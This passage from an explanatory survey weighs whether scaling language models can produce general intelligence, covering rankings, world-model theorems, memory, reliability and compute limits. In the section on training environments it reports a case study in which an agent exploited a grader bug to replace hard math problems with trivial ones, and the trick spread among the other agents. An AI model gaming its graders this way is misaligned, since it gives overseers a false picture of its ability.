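More recent comparisons include no newer ARC-AGI-3 result, but they show that leading models still have different strengths. ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of rankings based on users' votes, put Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first overall at the end of November. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was eighth overall but first for building web pages. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Fable 5.2 was ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon on a separate index of benchmark results. In *AI #197*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz found OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent but less useful in many ways.

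These differences are small. The 25-point gap between Gemini 4 Carbon and Fable 5.2 in the overall ranking means users would prefer Gemini in about 54% of direct comparisons. The votes also reflect users' tastes, not just the models' abilities. Unlike narrow systems, all these models can attempt the same wide range of tasks, and they differ mostly in how well they do them.

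## Whether scale is enough, and what else a general system would need

Developers built today's broad models largely by training larger networks on more data with more computing power. Some people expect further scaling to produce a general system. Others think at least one necessary part is missing and that no increase in scale will supply it.

### The strong scaling hypothesis

*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* describes the strong form of the scaling hypothesis as the claim that the structure of general intelligence is implicit in the statistical patterns of large, diverse datasets, and that a large enough model will extract it. The argument depends on three premises.

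The first premise is that predicting varied data rewards general methods. A model can better predict the next entry in a column of sums if it can add, and the last page of a detective story if it can work out who the murderer is. The experiments on task diversity support this premise for small networks, which stopped memorising once their training included enough tasks. But the reward for a particular method may be tiny. If a method helps with one prediction in 10,000 and reduces the loss on it by 2, the average loss falls by only 0.0002. Prediction also rewards a model for reproducing mistakes that people often make in its training text.

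The second premise is that larger models find these methods. Richard Sutton argued in his 2019 essay on the "bitter lesson" of AI research that general methods using more computation have repeatedly beaten systems built on human expertise. As Genewein and colleagues explain the reasoning, learning is a search through possible models and planning is a search through possible futures, so more computation means more search. They add that brute-force search fails even in chess, where strong programs need good rules of thumb to ignore most moves. Larger models can also find it easier to memorise, as happened in the regression experiment.

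The third premise is that a general system needs nothing that scale cannot provide. This is the hardest premise to test, because scores can rise for years before a missing component stops progress. For example, a model whose weights never change after training cannot permanently learn from a conversation unless it has a separate memory. One such gap would refute the strong hypothesis, but scale plus a few additions might still be enough.

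### What researchers and executives believe

Few researchers seem to defend the strong claim that scale alone is enough. Genewein and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, describe a "relatively broad consensus" that the current recipe is insufficient for human-level AGI. They define that recipe as training a large transformer on human data, finetuning it, freezing its weights, and then giving it tools and time to reason.

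A survey published in March 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) also found that 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. The wording leaves open whether a language model with a new memory system would still count as a current approach, so a researcher could answer "unlikely" and still expect AGI to come from today's models with some additions. The survey also predates all the models that did well on ARC-AGI-3.

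Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and one of the best-known critics, argues that predicting text will not lead to human-level intelligence and that a machine needs an explicit model of how the world works, which it can use to plan. Chollet criticizes how progress is measured. In Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*, he said that older benchmarks test knowledge more than reasoning, and that rapid improvement on ARC-AGI-3 would be real progress towards AGI. Scores on it have since risen very quickly, which by his criterion is real progress.

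Some executives say that AGI is already here. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying of GPT-6 Astra, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society points out that neither man gave a definition or a test. Both lead companies that profit from confidence in AI. Even if GPT-6 Astra is AGI, it would not confirm the strong scaling hypothesis, because its developers changed much more than its size.

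### The argument from human evolution

Supporters of scaling sometimes point to the human brain, which the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel describes as a scaled-up primate brain. She found that it has about 86 billion neurons, roughly as many as expected for a primate brain of its size. If evolution produced human intelligence mainly by adding neurons to an ape's brain, then adding parameters to a neural network might produce a similar gain.

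The total number of neurons cannot be the whole explanation. An African elephant has about three times as many neurons as a person, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, a region best known for coordinating movement. Its cerebral cortex has about 6 billion, compared with about 16 billion in a human, so the location of neurons matters as well as their number. A species whose brain follows the usual primate rule for neuron numbers can also still have new neural connections, a longer childhood or a special capacity for language.

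Accumulated culture is a rival explanation. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) cites the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that humans are distinctive because they learn from one another accurately enough for knowledge to build up over generations. Human brains reached roughly their present size well over 100,000 years ago, but writing is only about 5,000 years old, so the later gains must have come from something other than bigger brains. Genewein and colleagues add the division of labour, noting that Einstein could not have developed general relativity if he had needed to farm or hunt to survive.

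The two explanations may work together. Suppose each generation discovers one unit of knowledge and passes on a share f of everything it knows. The total then levels off at 1/(1 − f), the same formula as for Turing's chain of ideas. Raising f from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the total from 10 units to 100. A slightly better brain that copied others more accurately could eventually produce a far richer culture. An observer who saw only the results might mistake this for a sudden change in the brain.

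As Bakshi notes, human intelligence is the only case of general intelligence available for study. It shows that a brain built largely on the ordinary primate plan can support general intelligence, but not which difference from other apes was responsible, because brain size, language, childhood and social life all changed along the same lineage. The comparison with AI is also loose, because evolution had shaped the primate brain for millions of years before it enlarged, and a language model receives the products of human culture at the start of its training.

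### A profile of ten abilities

If AI systems lack something that a general system needs, an uneven profile of abilities might show where the gap is. Hendrycks and colleagues score AI systems on ten abilities, worth 10 points each. They based these abilities on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of statistical work on human test scores.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
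|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Solving new problems on the spot | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The score for retrieval, which includes avoiding invented facts, stayed at 4. The speed score did not change either, but slowness differs from an inability to store memories because a slow system can still finish a task.

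The profile no longer describes the best models. Hendrycks and colleagues' project website lists the same two models, and newer tests cover only parts of the profile. ARC-AGI-3, for instance, tests how well models solve new problems, and GPT-6 Astra's score on it suggests considerable progress since GPT-5.

The total also depends on how the scores are combined. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to simple averaging because, in people, an extreme weakness in one ability usually impairs the whole. It calculates the average with different exponents, some of which penalise gaps more heavily. One such average is the geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. It gives GPT-5 0% because one of the model's scores is zero.

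Filling one gap in a system's abilities could look like a sudden transition to general intelligence. If a developer gave GPT-5 a perfect long-term memory and changed nothing else, its simple average would rise from 57% to 67%, while its geometric mean would rise from 0% to 61%. However, even a single point for memory would raise the geometric mean to 49%, so much of the increase comes from the formula. The practical question is how many real tasks become possible once the gap is filled.

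*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes a more basic criticism. The ten categories prevent a system from passing on its strongest subjects alone, but they measure how many areas it covers, not whether it can handle conditions unlike those it trained on. The definition also doesn't specify whether a system may rely on a person to prompt it at each step. A high total would therefore be good evidence of breadth but weaker evidence that the system can learn new tasks.

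### A predictive model of the environment

A system can choose between actions better if it knows what each would lead to. Researchers call this knowledge a world model. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people also use the term for video generators, learned simulators and models that predict observations and actions together, so two researchers who both say that AI needs a world model may want different things.

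The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that an intelligent machine could do without an internal model of the world, because the world is its own best model. A robot can look at a chair and steer around it without predicting anything. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that, under certain assumptions, an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of how its environment works.

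Their world model is a table of probabilities. For each state s and action a, it gives the probability P that the next state will be s′. A goal may consist of several steps in order, and the number of steps is its depth, n. An agent is competent up to depth n if, for every goal of that depth or less, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. A perfect agent has δ = 0. Someone who only watches the agent's choices can then estimate every P with an error of at most

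√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The proof gives the agent a choice between two bets. Suppose that pulling a lever opens a door 30% of the time, and that the agent will pull it 100 times. Before starting, the agent raises its left hand to bet that the door will open at most k times, or its right hand to bet that it will open more than k times. The agent succeeds if its bet is correct. A competent agent raises its right hand when k is 20 and its left when k is 40. It switches when k is around 30, so an observer can infer the probability from its choices without looking inside the agent.

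The table shows the largest possible error for an event with a probability of 0.5.

| Depth of goals, n | Success compared with the best possible, 1 − δ | Largest error in the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 100% | 0.10 |
| 51 | 50% | 0.14 |
| 51 | 10% | 0.32 |
| 501 | 10% | 0.10 |

An agent that can pursue very long goals must have an accurate model, even if it often fails. The guarantee is weaker for rare events. With n = 51 and perfect performance, the error for an event with probability 0.01 may be as large as 0.02, so the agent could be unaware of it. The result does not apply to an agent that cares only about the immediate effect of its next action. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can be optimal without its choices revealing any of the probabilities.

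The proof assumes a finite environment whose rules never change, in which the agent sees everything and can get from any state to any other. It also assumes that the agent always makes the same choice in the same situation. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment and to agents that choose partly at random, though the latter must achieve more than half the best possible success rate. The paper also shows that a narrower set of goals is enough.

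The proof uses goals that may seem artificial, since they amount to bets on how often a door will open. It would not apply to an agent that was good at useful jobs but bad at such bets. Richens and colleagues partly answered this concern with an experiment in a random environment of 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents violated the proof's assumptions by failing completely at some goals, but the average error of the recovered model was still low and fell as the agents mastered longer goals.

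Richens and colleagues suggest that their theorem could help explain emergent abilities, because training on varied tasks forces an agent to learn a world model, which could in principle support tasks it never trained on. This is the closest thing to a proof that narrow training can lead to broad ability. But the bound on the error falls smoothly as n grows, with no threshold. The new tasks are also new goals in the same environment, and Richens and colleagues point out that adapting to a changed environment requires the agent to know more about what causes what. The theorem shows that the agent's choices contain the information in a world model, but it doesn't show that the agent uses that information to plan.

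Both sides can therefore cite the theorem. Supporters of scaling can argue that large models will acquire a world model as a by-product of learning many tasks. LeCun's supporters can argue that if a world model is unavoidable, developers should build one deliberately. Richens and colleagues agree that their result removes a key reason for avoiding explicit models.

Alibaba's researchers are deliberately building a world model by training a language model to predict what an environment will do next, such as what a computer will display after a command. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) argues that nobody has a general-purpose world model for the environments where language-model agents work, and that research has focused almost entirely on how agents choose their actions. Developers can use the trained model as a simulator for a separate agent, or use one model as both simulator and agent.

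### Lasting memory and continued learning

A new employee becomes more useful over several months by remembering colleagues' names, past corrections and plans that failed. A model with fixed weights starts every session with the same knowledge. The score of zero for storing memories refers to this ability, which includes linking new pieces of information, recalling stories and events, and following a user's preferences without being reminded.

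Developers can add a memory outside the network. The system saves records of past sessions, finds the relevant ones, and adds them to the model's input. *Hippocampus* (2026) describes one such module and names LoCoMo and LongMemEval as widely used tests of long-term memory. LoCoMo includes questions that require one fact, several facts, or reasoning about time. Its standard scores count the words an answer shares with a reference answer. Because a correct paraphrase can lose points under this method, the module's evaluation also used a language model as a judge. The evaluation also measured the delay and the amount of text the model had to read, since a memory is of limited use if searching it is slow or takes a lot of computation.

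Memory can greatly change what a model can do with the same weights, as GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed. However, recalling facts is easier than improving with practice. An agent can save a note that a client prefers short emails, but a mechanic would struggle to write down everything she has learned about how a failing engine sounds.

To learn in the second way, a system may have to keep changing its weights, but new training can overwrite old abilities, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Something similar happened when Llama 2 lost in-context learning during further training on Basque. Mixing in English prevented most of that loss, but a system that learns all day from many users would have to choose such mixtures itself. Genewein and colleagues still list continual learning as a large open problem. They also allow a broad definition of the term that includes saved notes,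 tools and documents. A very good external memory might make constant changes to the weights unnecessary.

### Learning from few examples

A general system must learn tasks for which little data exists. A company may have only a dozen examples of a rare fault, and a scientist in a new field may have none. Chollet's definition of intelligence therefore emphasises how efficiently a system acquires skills.

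Language models learn from far more words than people do. By a common estimate, a child has heard about 100 million words by the early teens, while Genewein and colleagues mention training collections of 3 trillion tokens, roughly 30,000 times as many. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because the child also sees, touches and moves, and has a brain that evolved to learn. The model also learns dozens of languages and far more facts than any person knows.

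It may be fairer to compare an adult with a fully trained model, and the evidence on that comparison has changed quickly. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, GPT-6 Astra used 51.7% fewer actions per level than human players on ARC-AGI-3. Models can therefore learn small, predictable games efficiently without a new kind of network. It is much less clear that they can learn as efficiently in a setting such as a hospital ward, where the rules are not fixed and feedback may take weeks.

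### Reliable action over long periods

Jobs that last for days require hundreds of decisions, and an early mistake can spoil everything that follows. Genewein and colleagues write that current models still struggle to make robust decisions in interactive environments, though both studies they cite as evidence are from 2025. METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview shows how much models have improved since then.

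However, completing half of all 16-hour tasks is a low standard for an employee. If the risk of failure is the same in every hour of a task, a system that meets this standard would complete 90% of tasks lasting about two and a half hours, but would reach 99% only on tasks lasting about 14 minutes. Real systems may depart from this pattern. An agent that detects and corrects its mistakes can do better on long tasks than the constant-risk assumption predicts, while one that makes more errors as its records grow will do worse.

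Closing a gap in reliability does not obviously require a new kind of system. If scale keeps reducing the chance of error at each step, systems will be able to finish longer and longer tasks, and the length may grow very quickly once errors are rare. Errors that scale does not reduce would be more serious. Genewein and colleagues name several candidates, including invented facts and vulnerability to malicious instructions hidden in a document. They say all of these problems have become less severe in newer models, but that it is unclear whether the improvement will continue.

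### Varied environments for training

Text mostly records the results of people's actions, so a model that learns from it rarely acts and observes the results itself. Genewein and colleagues note that this can mislead a model that learns to act by imitating people, because the data do not show what those people knew. For example, a doctor's notes may recommend an operation because of something she saw but did not write down, and a model that copies the recommendation does not learn the reason for it.

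Developers therefore train models in environments where the models can try things out, such as simulated computers and games. An early example is DeepMind's Adaptive Agent (2023), which trained on a very large set of automatically generated tasks. According to Genewein and colleagues, the later stages of training, which often include artificial tasks of this kind, have begun over the past year to use as much computing power as the initial training on text, or more. The theorem about world models and the robot experiments, in which greater variety improved transfer, both give reason to expect variety to help.

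Adding environments also requires more automatic grading, and agents can exploit a faulty grader. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 case study in which a group of agents tried to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group, though some agents reported the cheating. A developer who looked only at the scores would have seen what looked like a sudden gain in mathematical ability. A shortage of reliable graders may limit this kind of training more than a shortage of environments, especially for work that is hard to check, such as a long-term business plan.

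### Does scale only make narrow systems broader?

*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, a monograph by the independent researcher Boris Kriuk, argues that scale turns narrow intelligence into "broader narrow intelligence". Kriuk says a general system needs to cover a wide range of tasks, adapt to new ones without human help, and change its own structure to suit a problem. He accepts that scale has been a triumph for coverage. He finds only partial progress on adaptation, because people still choose the prompts, the finetuning data and the documents that a model retrieves. He finds almost no progress on structural change, because a transformer remains a transformer even when a decision tree, a simple series of yes-or-no questions, would suit the problem better.

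The point about human help is fair when experts must tune a model for each job. But if every instruction counts as tuning, a person who needs a description of the job isn't general either. The structural requirement is harder to accept. A person can draw a decision tree on paper without their brain turning into one, and a language model can write and run a program that builds one. Generality depends on whether the whole system can find a suitable method, regardless of where that method runs.

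Bakshi, a lawyer, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. He lists 23 requirements for general intelligence, drawn from AI research, anthropology, law and economics. They include causal reasoning, embodiment, cultural transmission and the ability to deal with other people's incentives. He argues that they belong to different levels of description and that none of them reduces to another, so progress at one level does not by itself bring progress at the others. He concludes that no single advance, including further scaling, can produce AGI.

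One of his main examples is symbol grounding, a problem the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad raised in 1990. Someone who knows no Chinese cannot learn it from a dictionary that defines every Chinese word with other Chinese words. Similarly, a model trained on text learns that "fire" goes with "smoke" and "heat" but never encounters a fire. Harnad argues that training on images does not solve this, because the images are only more encoded data. If so, it is hard to say what result would show that a machine's words are grounded. A robot that could find and put out fires would have the practical ability whether or not its words were grounded.

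Bakshi's argument is weakest where it infers that abilities described separately must also progress separately. Reading a contract and reading a recipe belong to different fields, and neither can be defined in terms of the other, but teaching a person to read improves both. Scale could likewise improve many of the 23 abilities through a shared cause, and the general factor in benchmark scores suggests that something like this happens, at least on written tests. Some of Bakshi's requirements also go beyond the definition of a general system, because they concern taking part in human institutions. He does attach benchmarks and conditions for refutation to five predictions, which makes his position easier to test than most.

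Genewein and colleagues discuss a limit that may apply even to a system with all these abilities. One of them, Alexander Lerchner, argues that models trained on human writing inherit human concepts and may be unable to form new ones from raw experience. The group imagines a modern model trained only on knowledge from before Newton and considers it highly improbable that the model could work out general relativity. That may be true, but no single person from that time could have done so either. Recent AI results, such as a proof about the equations of fluid flow, show that models can make discoveries, although a new proof may use only existing concepts. This limit matters more for superintelligence than for a system that matches a capable adult, since most adults never invent a fundamental concept.

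### Adding the missing parts

The main reply to these arguments is that developers can add what scaling alone doesn't provide. They already train models with reinforcement learning, let them reason at length, and connect them to search engines, programming tools and external memories. Genewein and colleagues think today's approach may develop fairly smoothly into AGI as developers add components rather than replace the whole design. They reserve the term "paradigm shift" for more drastic changes, such as a completely new network design or training procedure.

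AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* similarly divides possible advances into three kinds and uses the gaps in Hendrycks and colleagues' profile to judge which are needed. The smallest are ordinary engineering, the next are breakthroughs on the scale of OpenAI's first reasoning models in 2024, and the largest would reshape the field as pretrained transformers did. Reasoning models are an encouraging precedent because they brought large gains without replacing the transformer.

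The reply is strongest for components that already work outside the network, such as a calculator that corrects arithmetic errors or a database that stores facts. It is weaker where the components have to work closely together. A model with an external memory must select what to save, identify which old notes are relevant, and detect errors in them, and how well it does this depends on its own abilities. Adding a component may therefore bring little benefit until the model is good enough to use it, and a large benefit soon afterwards. A sudden gain could then come from combining scale with a new component, and someone who varied only one of them might miss it.

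Much of the disagreement is about what counts as scaling. If the term means only a larger network with more data, the need for an external memory refutes the strong hypothesis. The hypothesis becomes very hard to refute if scaling includes every addition developers have made since 2020, because any missing part can be counted as scaling once someone builds it. It is more useful to ask whether similar additions will close the remaining gaps, above all the lack of continued learning, or whether a different kind of learning system is needed.

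### Limits on computing power, data and electricity

Even if scale were enough in principle, developers might run out of resources first. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year computing power per dollar grows about 1.5-fold, investment grows about 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result about threefold. Together, these increase effective computing power about 11-fold a year, which they round down to 10. They stress that each figure is uncertain and that some published estimates are higher.

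Investment is probably the least secure of the three trends, since it depends on what AI earns. Suppose some ability needed 1,000 times today's effective computing power. At tenfold growth a year, developers would reach that level in three years. If spending stopped growing but the other two trends continued, it would take about four and a half years, and if only hardware kept improving, about 17. Better algorithms may also depend on large experiments, so flat spending could slow algorithmic progress too.

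Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that developers will exhaust the supply of high-quality text later this decade. Developers can also train models on video and on data that models generate, but repeated training on unfiltered model output can make models worse. Filtering works best when a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming. Data for those subjects may therefore grow much faster than data for others, which could make future models' abilities more uneven across subjects.

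The largest data centres now need about a gigawatt of electricity, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. The computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year. If that growth continued while energy efficiency improved 1.5-fold a year, a training run of the same length would need about seven times as much power after two years. Moving data between thousands of chips is also a constraint, because chips sit idle while they wait for data.
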